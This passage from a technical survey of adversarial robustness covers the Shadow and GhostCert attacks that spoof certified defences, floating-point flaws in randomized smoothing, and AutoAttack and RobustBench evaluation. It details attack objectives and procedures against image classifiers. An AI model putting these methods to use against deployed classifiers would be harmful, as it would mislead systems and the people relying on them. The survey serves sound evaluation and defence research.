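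Bai and colleagues use this reading to derive guarantees for unseen data. If the true distribution lies within the budget of the training sample, the worst case over that budget also covers the true distribution. But their bound on the distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks only as N^(−1/n), where N is the number of training images and n is the number of values per image. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, this factor is 0.996, so the sample size barely tightens the bound. Halving the factor would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. They also cite a bound that doesn't depend on n, but it requires further assumptions.

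Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, tested distributional training on natural shifts. Their attack penalizes the squared distance moved instead of setting a fixed budget. They show that attacking each point separately can move the points farther than necessary. In one example, the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the destinations gives the same final distribution with a total of 28.0.

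One of their remedies lets every image in a batch use the best end point found for any of them. The other computes all the moves with a single function, the gradient of a convex neural network, which rules out such wasteful crossings. They tested the trained CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, on two newly collected test sets (CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2), and on images with noise, blur and other corruptions:

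| Training | Original test set | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 83.1% | 81.9% |
| Per-image adversarial | 90.1% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Shared end points | 91.4% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 83.2% |
| Convex network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 82.8% |

Both new methods did better than per-image adversarial training in every column. Without an attacker, distributional training beat ordinary training only on corrupted images, by about one point. Ordinary training was still the best on the two new test sets, by three to five points, so preparing for the worst distribution lowered accuracy on the data closest to the shift this reading is about.

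## The Shadow attack: a wrong label with a valid certificate

A certified defence can prove that a label is stable even when the label is wrong. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced the Shadow attack, which makes a certified classifier mislabel an image and issue a large certificate for the wrong label, which they call a spoofed certificate. They attacked randomized smoothing, which certifies labels against ℓ2 changes, and CROWN-IBP, which certifies them against ℓ∞ changes. An unrelated 2022 attack casts physical shadows on road signs so that classifiers misread them.

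### How randomized smoothing certifies a label

Like Wasserstein smoothing, randomized smoothing classifies noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, but it adds the noise to pixel values instead of flows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The network that classifies the copies can have any size or architecture, and in 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

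Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy. Moving the image by δ changes this probability, and Cohen and colleagues prove how far it can fall. In the worst case, the network's boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, and p drops to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The label keeps more than half of the votes as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

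R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the certified radius. With an upper bound q on the probability of every other label, the formula becomes R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which gives the same result when q = 1 − p. For σ = 0.5, the radius grows with agreement among the copies as follows:

| Probability of the winning label | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

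Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defence estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 more, count how many get that label, and calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the bound is above one half, return the label with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

None of these steps uses the true label. The number of copies caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. In practice most radii are much smaller. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images and at a radius of 3 for 12%.

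### How interval bounds certify a label

Interval bound propagation can certify robustness to ℓ∞ changes, but it gives useless bounds for Wasserstein balls. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the range of each pixel or unit by its centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b changes the centre to Wμ + b and the half-width to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with 0), acts separately on the two ends of the range.

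An example network has two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The predicted class's score exceeds the only other class's score by h₁ − h₂. The input is (0.5, 0.3).

| ε | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bound on the lead | True smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.2 |

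The input gets a certificate at ε = 0.1 because the lead stays above 0. At ε = 0.2 it gets no certificate, although no change of that size alters the label. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the largest h₂, which requires a high x₁.

Gowal and colleagues found that a network can adapt to this weakness if its training loss includes the worst-case logits, which are the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible scores for the others. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed CROWN-IBP, which combines the interval bounds with tighter ones that use linear functions of the input. CROWN-IBP lowered the verified error, the share of test images without a certificate for the correct label, to 46.03% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 66.94%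 at 8/255.

### Why the perturbation has to be large

Ghiasi and colleagues wanted the altered image to look like the original, the classifier to mislabel it, and the certificate for the wrong label to have a large radius.

Attacks such as DeepFool and FAB can't meet the third aim because they stop close to the decision boundary. A smoothed classifier's votes are nearly tied there, so the classifier would abstain or certify only a tiny radius.

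The certificates themselves set a minimum size for the perturbation. If the original image has radius R, every image within R of it gets the original label. If the altered image has radius R′, every image within R′ of it gets the wrong one. No image can have both labels, so the two balls cannot overlap and

‖δ‖₂ ≥ R + R′

If the original image has a certified radius of 0.47 and the attacker wants the perturbed image to have one of 0.65, the perturbation must have an ℓ2 length of at least 1.12. By the same argument, if CROWN-IBP certifies both images at 8/255, at least one pixel value must change by more than 16/255.

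### The objective and its three penalties

PGD keeps a perturbation inconspicuous by limiting its norm. The Shadow attack replaces this limit with penalties, which allow a large norm if the change is smooth and keeps the colour balance. For a wrong class ȳ, it maximises

−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ)

where L is a loss that is low when the classifier certifies ȳ with a large radius, and the three λ values are weights.

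- C(δ) limits the overall change in each colour channel. It takes the average absolute change in red, green and blue, squares each average and adds them up.
- TV(δ) is the total variation. It adds up the differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, so it is low for a smooth pattern and high for specks. The attack uses a squared version.
- Dissim(δ) measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ at each pixel. Keeping it low means that pixels become lighter or darker without changing hue.

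With only the total variation penalty, the attack could shift a whole colour channel by any amount, because a constant shift creates no differences between neighbouring pixels. The colour penalty prevents extreme shifts.

The attack comes in two versions. The three-channel version optimises a separate change for each colour value, subject to the dissimilarity penalty. The one-channel version optimises a single change per pixel and copies it to all three channels, so the perturbation is grey and the penalty is always 0. For a CIFAR-10 image, that leaves 1,024 numbers to optimise instead of 3,072.

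### What the penalties allow

If an attacker brightens a 32 by 32 colour image by adding 0.1 to every value, and no value was above 0.9, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.1 · √3,072 ≈ 5.54. The table compares this perturbation with three others, using the total variation before squaring.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 length | Total variation | C | Dissim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value raised by 0.1 | 5.54 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
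| Grey gradient, from −0.1 at the left edge to +0.1 at the right | 3.30 | 19.2 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Only red raised by 0.1 | 3.20 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Every value randomly raised or lowered by 0.1 | 5.54 | about 595 | 0.03 | about 1.6 |

The changes in the first and last rows have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, so an attack with an ℓp budget treats them alike. The Shadow attack penalizes the uniform change very little and the random one heavily. With λ_c = 1, the penalty for the uniform change is 0.03. A rise in the wrong class's probability from 0.500 to 0.515 is enough to offset it.

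A length of 5.54 is far larger than typical certified radii. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports a mean certified radius of 0.449 for ordinary examples under randomized smoothing. Even the highest possible radius at σ = 1 (3.81) would be too small to cover the brightened image.

Uniform brightening may not change the label, but the penalties allow many other smooth patterns, and the attack has to find one that changes it.

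### Noisy copies and wrong classes

To get a large radius from randomized smoothing, the attack has to make the network give the same wrong label to nearly all noisy copies of the altered image. It therefore averages the loss over a batch of them:

1. Pick a wrong class ȳ and start from a small random perturbation δ.
2. Add δ to the image, and make 400 copies of the result with different Gaussian noise.
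3. Compute the average cross-entropy of these copies with ȳ as the label.
4. Adjust δ by gradient descent to lower this average plus the penalties.
5. Repeat for 300 steps.
6. Do the same for other wrong classes and keep the best result.

Ghiasi and colleagues compare this to finding a universal perturbation, which fools a network on many images at once. Here, the images are noisy versions of the same picture.

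On CIFAR-10, the search covered all nine wrong classes. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, and searching them all would have taken too much computation, so the researchers tried only ten. They allowed more than enough steps, since the attack converged after about ten steps in tests on ten CIFAR-10 images.

Against CROWN-IBP, the attack reuses the network's training loss on worst-case logits, with the wrong class in place of the true one. It doesn't need to average over noise because CROWN-IBP doesn't add any.

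### Results against randomized smoothing

The three-channel attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, and the one-channel attack found one for 98.5% of such images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the certified radii for natural and attack images.

| Dataset and σ | Natural mean | Attack mean | Difference | Natural SD | Attack SD |
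|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | +57% | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +17% | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | +38% | 0.234 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | +9% | 0.556 | 0.442 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | +3% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | −38% | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 | −38% | 0.519 | 0.322 |

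The spoofed radii are larger on average than the natural ones on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, although Ghiasi and colleagues write that they are larger across noise levels. On ImageNet, the spoofed radii are nearly 40% smaller at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, and the difference of 0.01 at σ = 0.25 is too small to be meaningful. The attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, which may have weakened it. It still produced wrong labels with substantial certified radii, but a user who trusted only unusually large radii would have had some protection.

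The tiny spread in the first row suggests that nearly every attack image reached the highest radius the sampling allowed. At σ = 0.12, about 200 copies that all get the same label would give a radius of 0.22 at 99.9% confidence, so this experiment probably used far fewer than 100,000 copies. More copies would have raised the spoofed radii.

The researchers also attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained. At σ = 0.5, adversarial training raised the mean certified radius of natural images from 0.47 to 0.60 but left the mean spoofed radius at 0.65.

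### Results against CROWN-IBP

For CROWN-IBP, the researchers used the one-channel attack on 34 released CIFAR-10 networks, 17 for each budget. They report an "attack error", which is the share of images for which the attack failed, either because the label stayed correct or because the wrong label had no certificate. Subtracting the mean errors from 100% gives the success rates:

| Budget and networks | Natural images with a correct, certified label | Attack images with a wrong, certified label |
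|---|---|---|
| 2/255, nine small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255, eight large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255, nine small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255, eight large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

On average, the networks certified wrong labels for attack images more often than they certified correct labels for natural ones. The paper's text and table give different results for the smaller budget, 2/255. In the text, attack images got certificates roughly 15% of the time, with an attack error just under 85%. In the table, the mean attack errors are 53.89% and 49.77%, and the most resistant network has an error of 65.74%. The 15% may come from an earlier or weaker version of the attack, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

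Attack errors were about 50% higher when the attack used ordinary cross-entropy instead of the loss on worst-case logits, because it is easier to find an image with a wrong label than one whose neighbors all share that wrong label.

The success rates may include some images that already had a wrong, certified label before the attack. Any image with such a label counts as a success, and these networks mislabel many natural images. Ghiasi and colleagues do not report how many of those mistakes were certified before the attack, so the perturbations could have caused a smaller share of the successes than the last column suggests.

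### Whether this breaks a certified defence

The certificates in these experiments are valid. A certificate with radius R′ for the altered image guarantees that every image within R′ of it gets the same label. The original image gets a different label, but it is more than R′ away, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee. Ghiasi and colleagues also say that their attack does not invalidate the certificates.

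The attack also leaves certified accuracy intact, and in this sense the title *Breaking certified defenses* claims too much. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy against any perturbation smaller than r. The Shadow attack succeeds with larger perturbations, which shows that the threat model is too narrow. The same argument motivates Wasserstein attacks.

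Ghiasi and colleagues are more convincing about how people might use certificates. An attacker can exploit a system that treats a large radius as a sign that the label is secure, and the paper concludes that certificates are "not always good indicators of robustness or accuracy". Suppose a CIFAR-10 system with σ = 0.5 accepts only images with a radius above 0.5. Judging by the means and standard deviations of the radii, it would reject around half of the natural images and accept most of the attack images.

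Wrong labels can also get certificates without an attacker. The smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of natural images correctly and abstained on about 1% when it used 10,000 noisy copies, so it mislabelled nearly a third. A wrong label gets a certificate whenever it wins clearly more than half of the noisy copies. The Shadow attack's contribution was to produce such cases deliberately, starting from images that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly.

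*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) generalizes the argument. A certified radius could be the distance from a clean image to an adversarial one, from an adversarial image to a clean one, or between two adversarial images with different labels. A user therefore can't tell from the radius whether someone has tampered with the input. The paper adds that the radius doesn't measure the effort an attack requires either, because attackers can use certificates to guide their search. This is slightly overstated, since a valid radius still sets a minimum size for any successful perturbation, even if the certificate makes it quicker to find one.

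### Spoofing certificates with smaller changes

The Shadow attack's perturbations are much larger than the minimum of R + R′. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) get closer to that minimum with GhostCert. They argue that the Shadow attack's penalties compete with its main goal, since every step has to trade a stronger certificate against a smoother image. GhostCert drops the penalties and uses PGD with a fixed ℓ2 budget, averaged over noisy copies. It changes only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier. To find them, it divides the image into regions with a segmentation model and keeps the five that best match a map of the network's attention.

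For one ImageNet photograph with a certified radius of 0.40, the Shadow attack spoofed a radius of 1.14 with a perturbation of length 13.28. GhostCert spoofed a radius of 1.23 with a perturbation of length 4; the minimum length for that pair of radii is 1.63. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, these lengths correspond to a root mean square change per value of 8.7/255 for the Shadow attack and 2.6/255 for GhostCert.

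Vo and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 correctly classified images for each setting. Their defences included an ensemble of three smoothed networks and DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying each copy. The table gives success rates at σ = 0.25 and shows a range where the rate varied with the budget.

| Defence and goal | GhostCert | Shadow attack |
|---|---|---|
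| Ensemble, any wrong class | about 100% | about 40% |
| Ensemble, one chosen class | over 80% | just over 20% |
| DensePure, any wrong class | 30–100% | 30–65% |

The rows for "any wrong class" may overstate how often spoofing works, because the appendix counts an attack as successful whenever the classifier does not certify the original label, even if it abstains. In a test on a single network with σ = 0.5 and a budget of 2, the classifier abstained on 84% of GhostCert's images. The row for a chosen class is better evidence of spoofing, because success there requires a certificate for that class.

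An attacker can benefit just from forcing a classifier to abstain, for example by putting a system out of action. Cohen and colleagues had already warned that a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius could cause an abstention by bringing the vote close to a tie.

GhostCert's choice of regions seems to explain little of its advantage when any wrong class will do. On 20 images, with the ensemble at σ = 0.5, the researchers replaced those regions with a random half of the pixels. The success rate fell from 35% to 33% at a budget of 2 and stayed at 90% at a budget of 10. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong class at the larger budget, however, it succeeded 30% of the time with GhostCert's regions and 5% with random pixels. Dropping the Shadow attack's penalties therefore probably explains most of the improvement when any wrong class will do.

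The spoofed radius of 1.23 is also the largest possible in this setup. Vo and colleagues certified each image with 1,000 noisy copies, and a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.23. In a user study, people picked GhostCert's image as the more natural one 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the budget.

Like the Shadow attack, GhostCert leaves the certificates valid. Vo and colleagues call the attack a cautionary tale about treating a certificate as evidence that the label is correct.

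### Using certificates to find small perturbations

Certificates can also help an attacker who wants the smallest change. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose an attack that runs in two stages:

1. While the label is still correct, move in the direction that narrows the gap between the two most likely classes. Make each step slightly longer than the certified radius, because no adversarial example lies within it.
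2. Once the label is wrong, move back towards the original image by slightly less than the new point's certified radius. The label has to stay wrong, because the certificate guarantees it.

The second stage uses the wrong label's certificate against the defence by stepping back towards the original input. FAB takes a similar step, but it always removes a tenth of the perturbation and may land back in the original class.

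Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged and that the certified radius, without sampling error, is exactly the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is at distance 1 from the image, a first step 5% longer than the radius reaches 1.05, where the label is wrong and the new radius is 0.05. Moving back by 95% of the new radius gives 1.0025, within 0.3% of the minimum distance.

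On real networks the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the search takes longer. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD and found adversarial examples for 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice it. Cullen and colleagues report that their attack found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. They tested it on smoothed networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on MNIST networks with interval bounds.

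The Shadow attack allows a large perturbation to make the certified radius for the wrong label as big as possible. The attack by Cullen and colleagues needs only a radius above 0, because an image with no certificate might prompt an inspection.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that defenders should keep certificates and class probabilities secret. This would slow down an attacker who can only query the system, but it would do little against one with white-box access, who can add noise to an image and calculate the radius themselves.

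### Certificates that are false

Spoofed certificates are true guarantees for wrong labels. In other cases the guarantee fails because an adversarial example lies inside the certified radius. Randomized smoothing allows up to a 0.1% chance of this per image because it estimates p from samples. Other failures come from how computers carry out the calculation.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that rounding can make a certificate badly wrong. Their simplest classifier takes one number x and outputs 1 if

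(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. A computer rounds the result of every operation, however, so it fails for some values of x. Numbers that the computer produced by adding noise to a almost always pass the test, because the rounding in that addition leaves a recognisable trace. Only 46% of the numbers produced by adding noise to 0 pass.

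With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the smoothed classifier therefore outputs label 1 at a and certifies a radius of 1.26. It outputs label 0 at the point 0, which is 0.82 away and so inside that radius. The standard lower bound on p would certify a radius of 1.9.

The proof for randomized smoothing relies on an overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. A classifier has to give the same label to any noisy picture that appears in both sets. With rounding and thousands of pixels, the two sets have almost no pictures in common, so a classifier can distinguish the copies of one image from those of the other.

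Voráček and Hein extended the trick to CIFAR-10. They built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, grouped into two classes, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The attacker here is whoever builds the classifier, perhaps a company that wants to pass a robustness test on a known set of images. The problem was not noticeable in ordinary networks, whose certificates hardly changed under a corrected procedure that accounts for rounding. This procedure adds almost no computation for images, so there is little reason not to use it.

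*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes another attack on certification, in which attackers tamper with the random number generator that supplies the noise. They can raise the certified radius to make a model look more robust than it is, or lower it so that the victim wastes computation on extra samples.

Certifiers can also contain programming errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler and colleagues, 2025) reports one in a certifier by Leino and colleagues, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change. The error made the certifier certify any input whose logits were all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary and its true radius is 0. An attacker with white-box access can find such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10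 models. In response, they wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the code meets its specification.

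## AutoAttack and RobustBench: which attacks decide a model's score

Most defended models have no certificates, so researchers rank them by their accuracy under attack. On RobustBench, that figure normally comes from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed in 2020 so that people testing a defence would not have to choose or tune an attack. AutoAttack includes FAB but not DeepFool, a Wasserstein attack or the Shadow attack.

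### The four components

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. **APGD-CE** is an automatic version of PGD. It takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy loss.
2. **APGD-T** uses the same algorithm with a targeted version of the DLR loss. It makes one run of 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. **FAB-T**, the targeted version of FAB, runs for 100 iterations towards each of the same nine classes.
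4. **Square Attack** sees only the classifier's scores. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

APGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. Whenever it halves the step size, it continues from the best point so far. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

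The targeted DLR loss for a true class y and a target class t is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

where z_y and z_t are the logits of those two classes, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Like FAB, this loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, which can stall PGD on cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 ℓ∞ defences. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 defences with cross-entropy and on 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the defences on which it did worse masked their gradients, and very large steps worked better there because they acted like a random search. Targeting made a bigger difference. On 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, APGD-T left a lower accuracy than the untargeted DLR attack, by up to 12.5 points, although APGD-T was given nine runs and the untargeted attack only five.

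### An image has to survive all four

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. This example shows what each attack would do to five images if it ran on all of them:

| Image | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken | Broken | Broken | Survives |
| 2 | Survives | Broken | Survives | Survives |
| 3 | Survives | Survives | Broken | Survives |
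| 4 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Broken |
| 5 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

No single attack brings accuracy below 60%, but together they break four of the five images, so the combined score is 20%. An attacker needs only one success per image, so averaging the four scores would be a mistake. In practice, each attack runs only on the images that earlier ones failed to break, which saves time.

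You can't tell from an attack's own score how much it lowers the combined score. FAB-T is the only attack that breaks image 3. If it had broken images 1 and 2 instead, its own score would still be 60%, but the combined score would be 40%, the same as without FAB-T.

### Retesting published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published or submitted papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original figure, which had taken 180 restarts of 200-step PGD. AutoAttack also lowered the reported accuracy of all nine randomised models they tested.

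The table shows robust accuracies, in per cent, for five of the CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031 for the last one).

| Network | Original paper | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
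| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The retest changed the order of the models as well as their scores. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the two with the highest reported accuracies were Zhang and Xu's and Wang and Zhang's. Under AutoAttack they came 17th and 22nd, below the older network by Mądry and colleagues, which came 10th.

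### What FAB-T adds

FAB-T alone gave the lowest robust accuracy on five of the 49 deterministic models and tied with APGD-T on a sixth. APGD-T was the strongest attack on 33 models and Square Attack on nine, eight of them MNIST networks. The two tied on the remaining model. APGD-CE was never the strongest. APGD-T was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the others was at least 58 points behind on at least one model.

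After APGD-T has run, FAB-T can lower a model's score by at most the gap between APGD-T's score and AutoAttack's. That gap was zero on all six ℓ2 networks. It was at most 0.30 points on 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and the other components may account for some of that.

The gap was larger on the other six networks, between 0.65 and 4.26 points. The original papers had overstated the robustness of these six by 23 to 40 points, so FAB-T and the other extra attacks seem to matter most where a defence causes ordinary attacks to overestimate robustness. The largest gap was on another network by Wang and Zhang, where APGD-T left 33.61% accuracy, FAB-T 31.19% and AutoAttack 29.35%. FAB-T must therefore have broken some images that APGD-T missed, amounting to at least 2.42% of the test set, though APGD-CE or Square Attack may have broken some of those too.

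Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes through the network that each component needs for an image that survives all four:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| APGD-T | 900 | 900 | 19% |
| FAB-T | 1,827 | 900 | 28% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 51% |

FAB-T therefore takes more than a quarter of the computation for each surviving image. On a typical adversarially trained network, it lowers the score by at most a fraction of a point. This computation is easier to justify for a new defence, because nobody knows in advance whether the defence's gradients will be reliable enough for APGD.

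### Choosing better targets

AutoAttack's two targeted attacks aim at nine wrong classes. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 of the 999 on ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues designed MALT to choose the nine more carefully. It takes the 100 classes with the highest scores, estimates the distance to each one's boundary using DeepFool's formula, and runs APGD towards the nine nearest, which need not be the nine with the highest scores.

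MALT calculates the distances only once, at the original image. This works if the network is close to linear between the image and its nearest adversarial examples. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions. They also found that linear approximations matched the logits of large robust networks fairly well along the path of an attack. On two ImageNet photographs for which AutoAttack found no adversarial example, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest scores.

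They tested MALT on four CIFAR-100 models at 8/255 and five ImageNet models at 4/255. These are four of the nine:

| Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 42.67% | 42.66% | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | 36.88% | 36.81% | 3.4 times |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 5.2 times |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L with a modified input stage | 57.96% | 57.94% | 4.9 times |

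MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus a few more on eight of the nine models. A gain of 0.06 points on ImageNet is only three of the 5,000 test images, so the main benefit is speed. FAB-T and Square Attack were also unnecessary on these nine models once APGD had better targets. When the researchers combined MALT's targets with FAB-T instead of APGD, the Swin-L network kept 60.64% accuracy, so FAB-T was less effective than APGD with these targets.

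All nine are strong models from RobustBench, which screens out the defences most likely to mask their gradients. MALT has no gradient-free component, so it could miss a problem like the one in Xiao and colleagues' network, where Square Attack was much stronger than APGD-T. MALT is a good first test, but an evaluator should still run a black-box attack on a new kind of defence.

### AutoAttack with SuperDeepFool

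Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced APGD-T with SuperDeepFool, their more accurate version of DeepFool, and called the result AutoAttack++. SuperDeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation, so they scaled down any result that exceeded the budget. They compared the two ensembles on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

| Accuracy on unaltered images | AutoAttack | AutoAttack++ | Gradients, AutoAttack | Gradients, AutoAttack++ |
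|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.7% | 82.3% | 82.1% | 1,259 | 600 |
| 90.3% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 1,469 | 668 |
| 89.4% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 1,240 | 432 |
| 88.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 934 | 715 |
| 89.05% | 66.4% | 62.5% | 846 | 614 |
| 88.02% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 721 | 511 |

The new ensemble needed 23% to 65% fewer gradients, and the researchers describe it as up to three times faster. The actual speedup is probably smaller, because the gradient counts leave out Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

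The four-point drops in the last two rows are doubtful. The researchers also report that SuperDeepFool and APGD-T fooled almost the same images, differing on only a handful out of 1,000, whereas a four-point drop would mean a difference of about 40. The fifth model appears to be one that Croce and Hein had tested, and their results for AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks ranged only from 66.4% to 66.7%.

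A second version runs SuperDeepFool first and then all four original attacks on the images it fails to break, so apart from random variation it can't be weaker than AutoAttack. It was up to twice as fast, because the slower attacks didn't have to run on images that SuperDeepFool had quickly broken.

### The rules of RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench* to separate defences that work from those that only make the usual attacks fail. They limited perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. The attacker has white-box access. Separate leaderboards report average accuracy on images with common corruptions instead of adversarial perturbations.

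The benchmark excludes three kinds of model:

- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient-based attacks can't make progress on them.
- **Models with random components.** The label for an image can change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy no longer means the same thing, and the noise also weakens standard attacks.
- **Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image.** Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

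Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, because some excluded features, such as randomness, can genuinely improve robustness. They prioritised reliable scores over accepting every defence, and said they would relax the rules if reliable standard tests for the excluded models became available.

A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, though the copy can stay private. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may list a model temporarily without a copy, using the submitters' own AutoAttack results, but they mark that entry as unverified.

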